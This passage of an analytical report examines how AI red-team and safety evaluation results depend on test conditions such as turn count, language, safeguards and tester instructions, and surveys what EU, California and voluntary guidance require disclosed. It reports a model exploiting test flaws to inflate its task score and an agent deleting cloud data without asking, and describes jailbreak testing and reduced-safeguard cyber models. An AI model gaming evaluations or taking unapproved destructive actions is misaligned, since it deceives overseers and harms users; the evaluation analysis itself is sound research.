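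The difference matters to a business whose setup matches neither test, such as one that runs an open model behind its own filters. Artificial Analysis distinguishes refusals by the provider's interface from refusals by the model. In a hypothetical example, two closed models each have a 95% refusal rate on harmful requests. The first model makes all of those refusals itself, while the second refuses 60% of the requests and its provider's filter blocks the other 35%. If a customer uses the second model through a service without that filter, the refusal rate could fall to 60%.

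*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, an earlier FAR.AI article, argues that companies should report safety results both with and without their safeguards. In the tests it describes, two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, scored similarly (70–75%) on potentially dangerous chemistry knowledge, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. A test of knowledge alone would have made them look similarly risky.

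The Safety Index also takes a weighted average of how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones, with more weight on refusals. Artificial Analysis includes harmless requests because a model that refused everything would be useless. Models that behave differently can therefore get the same score. If refusals had twice the weight, a model that refuses 99% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones would score about 89, and so would a model that refuses 90% and answers 88%. The second model fails to refuse ten times as many harmful requests. Someone who cares mainly about misuse should look at the refusal rate for harmful requests instead of the combined score.

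Artificial Analysis states that the first version of its evaluation focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns, including child abuse and help with weapons of mass destruction. It plans to add malicious tool calls, disclosure of personal data, deception and other areas later. A high score is therefore little evidence about the safety of an agent that can send email or read patient records.

The index also excludes requests where the right response is a matter of judgment. Other benchmarks cover some of these. *Introducing DualChem* (Sehwag, 2026) describes a benchmark of chemistry questions whose answers could support either legitimate research or harm. Scale AI developed it with input from CAISI, which the article calls by a newer name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A model could do well on the Safety Index and still handle such questions badly.

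Publishing test prompts lets outsiders judge whether the prompts resemble the misuse they care about, but it also lets developers train on them. One component of the index appears to be a version of Scale AI's *Fortress*, a set of more than 1,010 adversarial prompts written by experts, 500 of them public. Each prompt has a harmless counterpart. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private to prevent developers from training on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge what a score covers.

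### The case for fixed conditions

A leaderboard that adapted its test to each model's likely uses would cover deployment better, but its scores would no longer be comparable. FAR.AI points out that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one, which can show improvement but not whether either model is secure. Concordia AI, which tracks models from 15 developers, argues in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* that developers' own assessments are not standardised and that one-off outside evaluations do not show how risks change over time.

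OpenAI also defends fixed conditions for comparing models. It cites METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete by estimating how long a human would need for them. METR uses the same tasks, scoring method and small set of harnesses for all the models in a batch. When it changed its tasks and software, it disclosed the change and retested models. OpenAI has an interest in how outsiders test its models, and it asks capability evaluators to include a baseline run in Codex, its own product. But its argument about comparisons would apply equally to any other developer.

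Scores can be invalid even when test conditions are fixed. METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours, but human reviewers found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours. The same test can therefore rank models in the wrong order if some exploit its flaws more than others.

The choice of conditions can also change which model ranks as safer. In Cisco's results, Conley and Chang found GPT-5.4 much harder to attack in a single turn and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite harder to attack over several. If a leaderboard combined each model's single-turn and multi-turn rates in a simple weighted average, GPT-5.4 would look safer if more than about 35% of the attacks were single-turn, and Nova 2 Lite would look safer if fewer were. Neither order is wrong, but readers need the proportions, or preferably two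 separate scores, to know which order applies to their product.

If all the models were tested under the same conditions, one scope statement can cover the whole ranking, making the ranking easier to read than a collection of system cards. The statement should give the mix of single-turn and multi-turn attacks, the number of attempts, and what counts as an attempt. Where conditions differ between models, as safeguards do in the Safety Index, each entry needs its own note.

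Leaderboards could also list a model separately for each setting tested. Help Net Security reports that Cisco's researchers found no public benchmark or model card that showed differences like the one between Grok with reasoning on and off. Separate entries would show these differences, but testing every combination of settings quickly gets expensive. Two conversation lengths, two reasoning settings and three attempt budgets would require 12 tests per model. An evaluator with limited money could run one standard test on every model and add the other combinations only for the most widely used ones. A hospital could then use the standard test to rule out the weakest models and test the rest itself in the software its patients will use.

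## Whose use does the result describe?

A hospital's patients will not write to a chatbot the way a professional red-teamer does. Every red-team result comes from testers, who may be people or programs, and readers apply it to users. Reports often describe the testers but not the users. In invented report B, twelve testers played members of the public without specialist training. The result covers the public only as far as those twelve people imitated it well, and the report includes no evidence that they did.

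### Who the testers are

A clean result is more convincing when the testers are experts with inside information. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked with four private red-teaming organisations for more than a month. Many of their testers had developed techniques on earlier models. Unlike real attackers, they could read the reasoning of the monitor that decides whether to block a reply, and could see at once how the classifiers had labelled their messages. AISI's testers had the same access and also knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies. In every round before launch, they found universal jailbreaks for cyber tasks, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the ones they reported, but AISI expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

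If these testers had found nothing, that would have been good reason to think that less informed attackers would struggle too. Their success shows that jailbreaks exist, but someone without the live feedback would probably need longer to find one. Expertise can also leave gaps in testing, since a specialist in cyberattacks may never try what a frightened patient would type.

The number of testers matters because their skill varies so much. In Gray Swan's Arena, about 26% of testers ever broke a model. If a developer picked five of those testers at random, the chance that none of them had ever broken a model would be 0.74⁵, or about 22%. With twelve testers, it would be about 3%. Developers can reduce this risk by choosing proven experts, although experts with the same background may miss the same flaws.

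Testers can't write attacks or judge replies in a language they don't know. Some models in the 60-language study gave harmful answers much more often when prompts were translated, so if an English-speaking team finds no problems, that is weak evidence that the model is safe for patients who write in Portuguese.

### What the instructions ask for

Testers mostly look for what their instructions tell them to look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), including three researchers from the 2024 survey of red-teaming practice, studied this in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to more than 500 words. One exercise asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named one risk and listed its subcategories. Some didn't explain what would count as harmful.

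In the next experiment, the researchers changed the instructions and kept the attacker the same. They started with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and AISI. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological, and harm to a person's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the least detailed version named only the general category, the middle version named loss of life, and the most detailed named a particular poison.

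This produced 45 versions. For each one, an automated attacker wrote 100 prompts and refined them against five open models, making 22,500 attacks in total. The researchers removed failed responses and had another language model score the remaining 20,812 results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Detail about the risk: low / medium / high | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
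| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Examples of the target behaviour: without / with | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Definition of harm: without / with | 18.7% / 15.1% |

More detailed instructions lowered the success rate for physical harm and for autonomy, but for psychological harm the most detailed version had the highest rate, 22.7%. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the most detailed ones 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe harm triggers refusals that a vaguer request avoids. A red team told to pursue only the most notorious dangers might therefore report a lower success rate than a team with broader instructions.

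The researchers fitted a statistical model and found that the kind of harm named in the instructions affected the odds of success nearly as much as the choice of target model. A typical shift (one standard deviation) in the kind of harm changed the odds by a factor of about 1.24, compared with about 1.31 for the target model. From a starting success rate of 17%, those factors would give about 20% and 21%.

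That comparison depends heavily on which models the researchers attacked. Three of the five came from one developer, Mistral, and the other two belonged to a single model family. Two of the closed models in Cisco's study had single-turn success rates of 2.2% and 63.6%, so their odds differed by a factor of nearly 80. If the researchers had attacked models that different, the choice of model would have mattered much more. Naming a different harm may also have changed the results partly because the models resist some kinds of harm better than others, however testers word the request.

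The evidence on examples and definitions is weaker. Both were part of the original five sets of instructions, so the comparison is between five documents that differ in many other ways. The experiment also had no human testers, who might ignore or reinterpret an instruction that a program follows. The main patterns still appeared when the researchers used a stronger, unnamed commercial model as the attacker and as the target.

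Feffer and colleagues conclude that a success rate reported without the testers' instructions is "uninterpretable". That seems too strong for a test that found failures, because the failures exist whatever the instructions were. It fits better when a test found none, since testers whose instructions left out psychological harm had little reason to look for it. Publishing the exact instructions could help attackers, so the researchers suggest developers could instead describe features of the instructions, such as which risks they named and whether they gave examples.

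### Tests for teenagers

OpenAI's August update for GPT-5.6 includes its first dedicated evaluations for users under 18. OpenAI built them from some of the hardest examples from real use, including adversarial ones. It scored the replies against its standards for teenagers, which are stricter than the adult rules in areas such as eating disorders and sexual content.

| Share of replies meeting the standards for teenagers | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
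|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% |

OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. A rise from 63.5% to 80.8% would normally be significant with about 70 independent conversations per model, so the test sets may be small or OpenAI may have used a stricter test. The update doesn't give the sizes of these test sets.

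It also does not state whether teenagers wrote the original conversations. If adults wrote most of them, the test measures whether Sol applies the rules for teenagers, but it may miss problems caused by how teenagers write. OpenAI consults doctors and an expert council in its work on teen safety, and their advice can improve the rules without making the test messages more like a teenager's.

The stricter rules apply only to users whom OpenAI believes may be under 18. Suppose that its system recognises 80% of teenagers, and that on difficult prompts about eating disorders the model breaks the standards for teenagers 19% of the time when it treats the user as a teenager and 40% of the time when it treats the user as an adult. The failure rate for all teenagers on those prompts would then be

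0.8 × 19% + 0.2 × 40% ≈ 23%

The 19% is Sol's rate in the table, and the other two figures are invented. A reader would need real values for both to apply the result to teenagers in general.

### Simulated people in distress

OpenAI uses simulated users in its tests for mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. Unlike a fixed test conversation, a simulated user can react to the model's replies, so problems can develop over a long exchange. OpenAI calls these users "realistic, yet adversarial" and scores every reply in the conversation.

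Neither the July card nor the August update explains how OpenAI built the simulated users, how long the conversations ran, or whether anyone compared the simulated users with real people in distress. The update does include one indirect check. On self-harm, 90.1% of the August Sol's replies were safe, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced, a statistically significant decline. But OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm when it tried the new model in online experiments.

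The simulated users may have been harsher than real ones, which would be acceptable in a stress test. Alternatively, the online experiments may have included too few people in crisis to reveal a decline. OpenAI says it will investigate the discrepancy. Until it does, neither result is a good estimate of how Sol treats people at risk of self-harm.

The score is also hard to apply to a person because it is measured per reply. If 90.1% of replies are safe and each reply is independent, about 35% of ten-reply conversations would be safe throughout. If the unsafe replies all fall in the same few conversations, that share could be about 90%. A hospital would want to know the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply.

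Experts can check whether an automated judge identifies bad replies. In 2025, experts working with OpenAI assessed replies to difficult mental-health conversations (n = 677) and found 39% fewer undesired replies from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But to learn whether a simulated user behaves like a person in crisis, experts would need to compare its messages with real ones. OpenAI kept both the under-18 and the simulated-user tests in its October update for GPT-6 Sol and Luna.

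### Replaying past conversations

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI ran the deployment simulation described earlier, with Sol rewriting only the final reply in past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5. Using an automated grader's labels, OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 turns with Sol would violate its harassment policy.

OpenAI predicted that Sol would break its content rules about as often as GPT-5.5 on average. Two categories showed statistically significant changes. Violations involving sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, and those involving mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Both findings are tentative because OpenAI used a 10% significance threshold and did not correct for testing several categories. If there were ten independent categories and no real changes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 65%.

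OpenAI also checked the method by using GPT-5.5 to replay its own conversations and comparing the results with what had happened in real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2, which would put the harassment rate between about 7 and 10 per 100,000. Larger errors were mostly in the rarer categories.

Even an accurate simulation describes only the people in its sample. OpenAI used conversations only from people who let it use their data to improve its models, and it excluded conversations with images or other media. People who opt out may use ChatGPT differently. Suppose that they have 30% of the conversations and that harassment violations are three times as common in them. The overall rate per 100,000 would be

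0.7 × 8.6 + 0.3 × 25.8 ≈ 13.8

The same kind of selection affects some of OpenAI's voice tests, which use audio from users who chose to share it.

Replacing only the final reply also limits which behaviours can appear. GPT-5.5 wrote every earlier reply, so the simulation cannot show whether Sol's replies would have made the conversation worse over twenty turns. The user never sees Sol's answer, so they cannot respond by pressing harder or trying a new approach, as a determined attacker would. The estimate also leaves out ChatGPT's other safeguards, which may block some harmful replies before users see them.

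Long conversations may also have too little weight, because OpenAI sampled conversations uniformly. If 90% of conversations have two turns and 10% have eighty, the long ones contain about 82% of all replies. But if OpenAI took one reply from each conversation, the long ones would supply only 10% of the sample.

For coding agents, OpenAI replayed its own staff's work, using a second model to imitate the tools. To test how realistic the replays were, it asked a grader to pick the real run from each pair. The grader picked the replay 42% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions a user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, though the absolute rates were low.

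OpenAI suspects that these actions are partly due to Sol's persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which OpenAI's staff use widely. A hospital's programmers might see fewer such actions at lower settings, but they might also supervise the agent less closely than people who build such models.

### Verified users with weaker safeguards

OpenAI relaxes its safeguards for some users. A security team may need a working attack to prove that a flaw is real, and a biology laboratory may need help that OpenAI withholds from the public. Under trust-based access, OpenAI first verifies who these users are and what they do.

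OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for approved security workers. Daybreak Blue removes the system-level cyber guardrails from GPT-5.6 Sol. Daybreak Red provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of Sol that OpenAI trained to refuse fewer high-risk requests. OpenAI measured how often each configuration completed advanced cyber requests, running every model at its highest publicly available reasoning setting.

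| Access | Model and safeguards | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Default | GPT-5.6 Sol with system-level guardrails | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol without those guardrails | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the guardrails barely changed Sol's result because its trained refusals stopped nearly all the requests. The guardrails may still be useful, since they matter most when an attacker has already got past the refusals, and OpenAI does not describe these requests as jailbreaks.

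The meaning of the 95% depends on who makes the request. A model fails if it refuses to help a verified tester who has permission to attack a company's network, but it also fails if it helps an anonymous user who makes the same request. OpenAI therefore needs separate scope statements for Sol with default access, Sol with Daybreak Blue, and GPT-5.6-Cyber. It also needs one for teenage users, because different rules apply to them.

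The difference between access levels persists in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced another specialised model, with its own system card, in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that this model completed 95% of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while GPT-6 Astra with Daybreak Blue refused them all. Astra's refusals are therefore not evidence of how the Cyber model behaves.

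For authorised attackers, a more useful safety question is whether the model stays within the systems they have permission to test. According to ETV Bharat, GPT-6 Cyber avoided out-of-scope services in 99.93% of tests without a deployment prompt and in 100% with one. A customer who removes or rewrites that prompt should not rely on the 100% figure.

These results also depend on the assumption that the person using the account is the person OpenAI verified. An attacker who stole a Daybreak account would have a trusted user's access. OpenAI announced that individual Daybreak users would have to use hardware security keys from 1 September 2026, which should make such theft harder.

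OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) covers a biology model that OpenAI built for trusted research organisations by training GPT-5.5 further. OpenAI leaves out results from outside biology because it considers the model's other capabilities comparable to GPT-5.5's and gave it the same safety training. The assumption that GPT-5.5's results carry over is clear enough for an outsider to question. Extra training could change what a model refuses even if its other abilities stay the same, so repeating some of GPT-5.5's refusal tests on the new model would be a useful check.

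Safeguards can also change for an ordinary customer. OpenAI may apply stricter blocking to an account that shows signs of misuse, or suspend it. A business that uses the programming interface can send OpenAI an identifier for each of its own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person instead of the whole business. If the hospital leaves these identifiers out, one patient's misuse could lead to restrictions on everyone who uses its software.

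## What do standards, guidance and laws require to be stated?

No rule clearly requires developers to report most of the deployment conditions that a red-team result covers. The European Union and California both require developers to describe their models and give some account of their testing, but neither lists the conditions of a red-team test that a developer must disclose. The more specific requests are in voluntary codes and guidance for developers and evaluators.

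### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the tasks the developer intends the model to perform, the acceptable use policy, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and the training process.

Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models, must also carry out adversarial testing. Annex XI requires them to document their evaluation strategies and results, including criteria, metrics and how they identify limitations. Where applicable, they must also describe in detail their measures for adversarial testing, such as red teaming.

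Annex XI doesn't mention the number of turns or the languages. A regulator could reasonably expect a detailed description of a red team's work to include both, but a developer could also describe its team, schedule and procedures and leave them out. Annex XI mentions modality only as a property of the model, so a developer whose model accepts photographs has to record that fact whether or not its red team ever sent the model one.

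The hospital would not normally see this documentation, which developers give to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. A business that builds a model into its own software instead receives the information listed in Annex XII, such as intended tasks, input formats and maximum input size. Annex XII does not list evaluation results. The hospital could learn from the maximum input size how long a conversation the model can accept, but not how long the testers' conversations were.

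### The EU code of practice

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for these developers in July 2025. Developers that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply with the Act, while those that don't must show compliance in some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Appendix 3 of that chapter deals more directly with test conditions. According to *Best Practice*, a July 2026 guide for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the appendix requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it reflects the model's behaviour and not a flaw in the test, and externally valid if it carries over from test conditions to real-world conditions.

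A developer can support a claim of external validity by documenting the test environment and how it differs from real use. That record would contain much of what a scope statement needs. An explanation of why the result should hold despite those differences would be a linking assumption.

Under the appendix, signatories should also match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and give the model tools and scaffolding equivalent to those they expect it to have in use. If a developer plans to sell a model that reads and sends email, a test in a plain chat window would not meet this standard.

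The chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so a poor reply to a hospital patient with an eating disorder would usually fall outside it. Signatories also send their full model reports to the AI Office and publish only summaries, and only when these are necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The code may therefore lead a developer to record its test conditions without disclosing them to customers such as the hospital.

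### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of frontier models (those trained with an exceptionally large amount of computing) to publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified one. The report can be part of a system card and must include the languages the model supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use.

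OpenAI did not state the languages used in testing in any of the five test descriptions compared earlier. SB 53 would not have required it to, because the law asks developers to state which languages a model supports, not which languages testers used to attack it. A developer could correctly list English and Portuguese even if its red team worked only in English.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law does not set out what a summary has to contain. An invented summary such as "We assessed the model for catastrophic risk with help from two outside evaluators and found that it was below our threshold" would mention all the required subjects without giving any test conditions.

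The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most of the risks a hospital would want to know about in its patients' conversations with a model are below that threshold.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that announced a clean result on biological weapons without disclosing that its testers had stopped after one turn might conceivably breach this rule, depending on what a court considered misleading. The rule may discourage the worst omissions, but it does not specify what a developer should include.

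### Public guidance on evaluations

Public bodies have written more detailed guidance, but two of the main documents are not about red teaming. One is NIST AI 800-2, a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in January 2026. It covers automated benchmark evaluations, in which software gives a language model a set of tasks and scores its answers. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary. NIST accepted comments until 31 March, and a search found no final version.

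The draft has sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff but hopes it will also help people who read evaluation reports, including buyers of AI systems. CAISI, the part of NIST that produced the draft, expects to write voluntary guidelines for other types of evaluation later. For now, a red team could borrow from the draft but would have to decide for itself how to report features that a fixed benchmark lacks, such as attackers who learn from each attempt.

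In August, NIST (2026) asked for comments on a newer draft, AI 200-2, which covers how to design an evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes the draft's four-stage method, with which organisations build assessments around their own objectives. The method applies to agents and multimodal models. The hospital might find it useful for testing its own product, but a method for designing tests does not require a supplier to disclose anything about tests it has already run.

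The *Best Practice* guide builds on NIST AI 800-2. It comes from the network also known as NAAIMES, whose ten members include the US, the UK, the EU and Japan. The guide covers automated evaluations, mostly of capabilities. It excludes red teaming, even simple automated tests of refusal. It also excludes agentic evaluations, the interpretation of results, and propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way.

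These exclusions cover most of what a clean result involves. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities. By that definition, the network's guide leaves out safety evaluations in general, including red teaming.

Some of the guide's advice would still improve a red-team report. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators define precisely what they are measuring and acknowledge what they exclude. If they revise their prompts over several runs, they should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With this record, a red team could show how much its attacks improved during a campaign.

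The guide also states that scoring should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings can differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do, since a prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. A red team could likewise adapt its attacks to each model while using one judge and one scoring rule.

### A guide to what evaluators should disclose

The most useful public document for readers of red-team results is the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a blog post on a Canadian government website and part of a series by the network's members. It applies to evaluations of all kinds, including tests of safeguards. The guidance is voluntary, and evaluators face no penalty for ignoring it.

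The post asks evaluators to state why they ran a test and which contexts of use it applies to. For instance, they should say whether the test represents a typical user, a specialist or someone with malicious intent, and whether that person asks once or tries hundreds of different wordings. Readers need enough of this information to judge how far the result generalises. This is close to asking for a scope statement, although the post does not use the term.

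Evaluators should also describe the test material, including its languages and whether it is public. They should identify the model version, any system prompt, and other settings that could affect the result. If a language model acted as the judge, they should give its version and prompt and state how far people checked its decisions. Evaluators should also disclose any relationship with the developer.

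Invented report B from the first section gives the languages, tools, filters and number of turns, but it would also need to state the model version, the system prompt and the identity of the judge. Without the model version, a hospital that received the report a year after the test could not tell whether it described the model now on sale.

Report B also lacks a confidence interval, which the AAIMES Network post recommends for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly might be no better.

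For a clean result, the interval depends heavily on the trial unit. If report B's 600 attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.5%. If each of its twelve testers instead ran one campaign, and a reader wants to know how often a campaign like theirs would succeed, the calculation is

1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 22%

Both limits are correct, but they measure different things. An evaluator could report an interval, as advised, and still mislead readers by not explaining what was counted.

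The post recommends that evaluators be open by default but accepts that they should withhold some material, such as prompts that would help an attacker. It suggests sharing more with trusted bodies and the developer than with the public. It predicts that reporting templates will become more common and links to one from CAISI, but warns that overly rigid formats could encourage developers to game them.

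### OpenAI's three kinds of claim

OpenAI's May 2026 playbook contains the most complete request for test conditions to be stated. It is written for outside evaluators, and OpenAI hopes it will influence national and international standards. Evaluators are not required to follow it, but OpenAI can encourage them to because they depend on the company for access.

OpenAI starts by identifying the claim an evaluation is meant to support, and distinguishes three kinds. A capability claim is about what a model can do when testers try hard to get its best performance. A safeguard claim is about whether protections withstand a particular kind of attack. A comparison claim is about how different models perform under equivalent conditions.

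How to count a refusal depends on the kind of claim. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in none of 50 independent runs, but refuses to try in 30 of them. The refusals count as successes for a safeguard claim but as missing data for a capability claim, since they do not show whether the model could have done the task. Only the other 20 runs tested its ability, so the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate rises from about 6% to about 14%. For this reason, OpenAI asks evaluators to report how many samples refusals affected.

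For each evaluation where the ability to act as an agent matters, OpenAI wants reports to cover six items, subject to security and confidentiality:

- the claim
- the content of the evaluation, in enough detail to show which skills, behaviours or failures it tests
- the tested system, meaning the model, reasoning setting, tools, harness and safeguards
- the budget, in turns, tokens, attempts, elapsed time and cost
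- the methods that testers used to draw out the behaviour, and how closely the test reflects the broader claim
- checks for problems that could make the result invalid, such as a model that exploits a flaw in the scoring or recognises the test.

The fifth item is the closest any of these developers comes to asking for a linking assumption. An evaluator who tested ten-turn conversations and made a claim about eighty-turn support chats would have to explain how closely the test conversations reflect those chats.

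The budget item also includes the expected cost of each success, where that applies. With repeated independent attempts,

expected cost per success = cost per attempt ÷ success rate

If each attempt costs $3 and 1% of attempts succeed, an attacker would pay about $300 on average for one success. Many attackers could afford that, even though a 1% success rate sounds low. If no attempts succeed in testing, the calculation would divide by zero, so an evaluator has to use the upper limit on the success rate instead. With a limit of 0.5%, the expected cost of one success is probably above $600.

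None of the playbook's six items mentions language, modality, sample sizes or confidence intervals, though evaluators could include language and modality when they describe the content of the test. OpenAI also leaves open how outside evaluators should test for misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue aims its developer did not intend.

OpenAI's system cards do not consistently meet the standard that its playbook sets for other organisations. Of the five tests compared earlier, all from cards published after the playbook, OpenAI stated the reasoning setting for only one and the turn limit for none. The playbook's list is meant for other organisations and for tests that involve agents, so OpenAI has not broken a promise, but it evidently believes that readers need this information.

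### Anthropic's advice on safety evaluations

In *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026), Anthropic makes recommendations based on its own experience. It writes that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. The quality of the claim therefore depends on the quality of those evaluations.

Anthropic's advice on reporting is fairly general. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company recommends that developers report statistical uncertainty, check automated graders against human experts, and document the test configuration so that others can reproduce the result. A developer that fully followed the last recommendation would have to record most deployment conditions, because nobody can reproduce a test without knowing the tools, settings and number of turns.

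Anthropic is more specific about interaction length, warning that a model may respond well to a first message and badly by the fifth. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic fails a model if it gives an inappropriate response at any point in a simulated conversation. This rule gives the share of conversations with at least one unsafe reply, which is the figure the hospital wanted in the previous section.

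This kind of score is hard to interpret without the length of the conversations. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, about 10% of ten-turn conversations will contain an unsafe reply and fail, compared with about 39% of fifty-turn ones. Two developers could therefore apply Anthropic's rule to equally safe models and publish very different results because their conversations differed in length.

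Ryan reports that, after incidents involving its own evaluations, Anthropic temporarily stopped running many of the ones that give models internet access. That was a sensible precaution, but offline tests may not cover a product that can browse the web. A system card based on tests from this period would need to state which of them ran offline.

Anthropic gives more concrete advice to grant applicants in *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, which accompanies a $5 million programme for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing. The advice is not binding, but applicants have an incentive to follow it.

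Anthropic tells applicants to match the way they access the model to the risk they are making claims about. For example, they should not test through the programming interface to study risks in a consumer chatbot. Applicants should also consider images, audio and documents where relevant, account for regional and linguistic differences, and state how simulated users may differ from real ones.

As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for complex multi-turn tests and at least 1,000 for simpler single-turn tests. If a model passed every item, and the items were independent, the 95% upper limits on its failure rate would be about 3% and 0.3%, respectively. The multi-turn minimum is understandably lower, since long conversations take more work to create and grade. But the upper limit is then ten times higher for long conversations, where safeguards may be less reliable.

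### Proposals from researchers and standards bodies

STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, covers benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. It draws on consultation with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, and includes a three-page template. Developers who use it describe the model version they tested, the state of its safeguards, how they drew out its abilities, and the uncertainty in the results. They also explain how the results affected their conclusions about risk.

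STREAM is a voluntary proposal about capability tests. Its questions about safeguards and test methods would suit a red-team report, but it would need additions to cover conversation length, adaptive attackers and the harmful goals they pursued. *Evaluation Cards*, the 2026 format mentioned in the first section, and a statistical template from Kaur are also proposals.

The standards bodies ISO and IEC have worked on a technical specification for red teaming as part 7 of their 42119 series on AI testing. Buyers could eventually cite it in contracts, but in 2025 it was still in development.

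### Which conditions each document names

The table compares six of the documents. It leaves out NIST AI 800-2 and the network's *Best Practice* because they concern other kinds of test. "State" means testers should report the condition, and "match" means they should choose a condition that suits the use or attacker. "Model" means the developer must describe the model but need not describe how the condition applied in the test. A dash means the document does not name the condition, although a broader requirement may cover it.

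An evaluator who followed both OpenAI's playbook and the AAIMES Network's post would state every condition except modality, the only one of the nine that none of the six documents specifically lists as something testers should report. In its contract with its supplier, the hospital could require everything on both lists, plus modality, which is more than either law requires.

| Condition | EU AI Act, Annex XI | EU code, Appendix 3 | SB 53 transparency report | AAIMES Network post | OpenAI playbook | Anthropic wellbeing guidance |
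|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Law | Voluntary code | Law | Voluntary guidance | Company recommendation | Advice to grant applicants |
| Interaction length | – | – | – | – | State | Match |
| Modality | Model | – | Model | – | – | Match |
| Language | – | – | Model | State | – | Match |
| Tool access | – | Match | – | – | State | – |
| Harness | – | Match | – | State (system prompt) | State | Match |
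| Reasoning setting | – | – | – | – | State | – |
| Safeguard configuration | – | – | – | – | State | – |
| Test budget | – | Match | – | State (number of tries) | State | – |
| User population | – | Match | – | State | Match | State |

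## What should a scope statement contain?

Makers of driverless vehicles already have to state the conditions in which their systems should work, known as the operational design domain (ODD). The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) defines an ODD as the operating conditions for which a manufacturer designs a driving system, including any limits on place, environment and time of day.

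The rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself, show how specific an ODD can be. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the car may not exceed 30 km/h, and the manufacturer sets the exact limit to suit the parking area. If the ODD does not allow occupants, the system may operate only when no person or animal is in the car. If the system detects misuse or damage, it must immediately bring the car to a safe stop. The manufacturer chooses test scenarios that fit the ODD, and the approval authority can add others.

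A United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the draft rules emphasised defining the operational design domain (ODD). Manufacturers would also have to show that they had validated the system for its intended scope and then monitor it in use.

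### What carries over from driving

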